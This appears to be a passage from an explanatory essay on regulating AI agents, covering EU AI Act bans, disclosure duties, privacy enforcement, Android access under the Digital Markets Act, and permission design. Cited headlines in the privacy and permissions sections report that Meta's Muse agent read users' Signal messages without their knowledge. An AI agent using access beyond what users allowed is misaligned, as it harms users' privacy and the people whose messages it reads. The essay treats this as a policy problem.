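A model's modalities are fairly easy to assess because developers build them in through training. Tools are harder to assess because users and outside programmers add many of them later. OpenClaw gained tools for phone calls and meeting notes without anyone retraining the models behind it. A Commission official who assessed one of those models at release could not have listed the tools it would have a year later.

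Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines apply the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but not from written text. A call centre therefore may not use AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, but this ban does not stop it from analysing its customers' voices in the same way. The ban also does not cover a program that infers an employee's mood from a transcript of the same call.

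The article also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Its restriction on identifying people at a distance in real time applies only to law enforcement, so it would not cover a café customer who uses smart glasses to identify the woman at the next table. The company supplying the face search could still violate the database ban or the EU's privacy law.

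Article 50 requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If Robb had sold his keyboard in Berlin this autumn, the buyer should have learned that software was answering him, but he would still have received the address. Organisations that use permitted emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, so the call centre's customers get a warning but no right under this article to refuse. The US Federal Communications Commission's ruling on AI voices is stricter for the calls it covers because it requires consent, not just disclosure.

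Privacy regulators can limit how companies use the data an agent has collected. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission got the social network X to stop training AI on other people's data that its agent Grok Bot had gathered. Such data could include holiday photographs that someone sent to a friend who had connected the agent. Antena 3 reports that Meta has agreed to a voluntary scheme in Britain for monitoring and reporting on its agent Muse, and that the British data regulator is preparing guidance on agents.

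### A law that opens a channel

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms, can widen AI systems' access to devices. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Google security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman write that the Commission wants Android to give deep system access to AI agents that users download. They argue that the final measures undermine Android's security.

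Google has a commercial interest in the outcome, because its own Gemini assistant already has deep access and rivals would gain from the change. The security concern could still be valid, since more agents with this kind of access would mean more companies whose mistakes could expose a phone. Signal's request offers a partial solution. If an app could exclude every agent on the same terms, including Google's, the Commission could open Android to competitors without giving them access to Signal's messages.

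### Consent fatigue, lost usefulness and data already read

Another prompt may give a company proof of consent without giving a tired user any more control. A deployer can reduce the number of prompts by making most decisions in advance, as the hospital does with its templates. Good defaults also help. Signal's iPhone block shows no prompt until someone tries to take a screenshot, so the question is about something the person is doing at that moment. But someone else still chooses the default, and most users will never revisit it, whether it is Muse's notification access or Signal's block.

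Tight limits also make assistants less useful. An agent without access to messages can't tell four friends about the concert it has booked. Narrower permissions preserve much of the benefit. The agent could see when the user is free without seeing why, pay with a single-use card, and draft a message for the user to send. This adds a few seconds for most users. For someone who operates a computer through an assistant because they can't use a mouse, access to the whole screen may be the main benefit, and each extra step is harder. Apple's recent restrictions on accessibility tools could affect such users if they also apply to the programs the tools were meant for.

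Permissions are also much easier to give than to take back. On 16 November Apple released a test version of its Mac software that separates accessibility access from broader control of the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that permissions people had already granted stay in effect. According to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026), the new permissions for agents offer similar abilities with more warnings. Those warnings help only people who have not yet decided whether to grant access. Apple could have cancelled the old permissions and made everyone choose again, but that would have broken working software, possibly including programs that disabled people rely on.

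Cancelling a permission doesn't delete the information an agent has already collected, so the hospital should decide before the trial starts what the assistant may store. Storing only the patient's name and new appointment time would leave little to delete when the trial ends, whereas storing whole emails would require the hospital to find and delete the copies in the assistant's memory, logs and backups.
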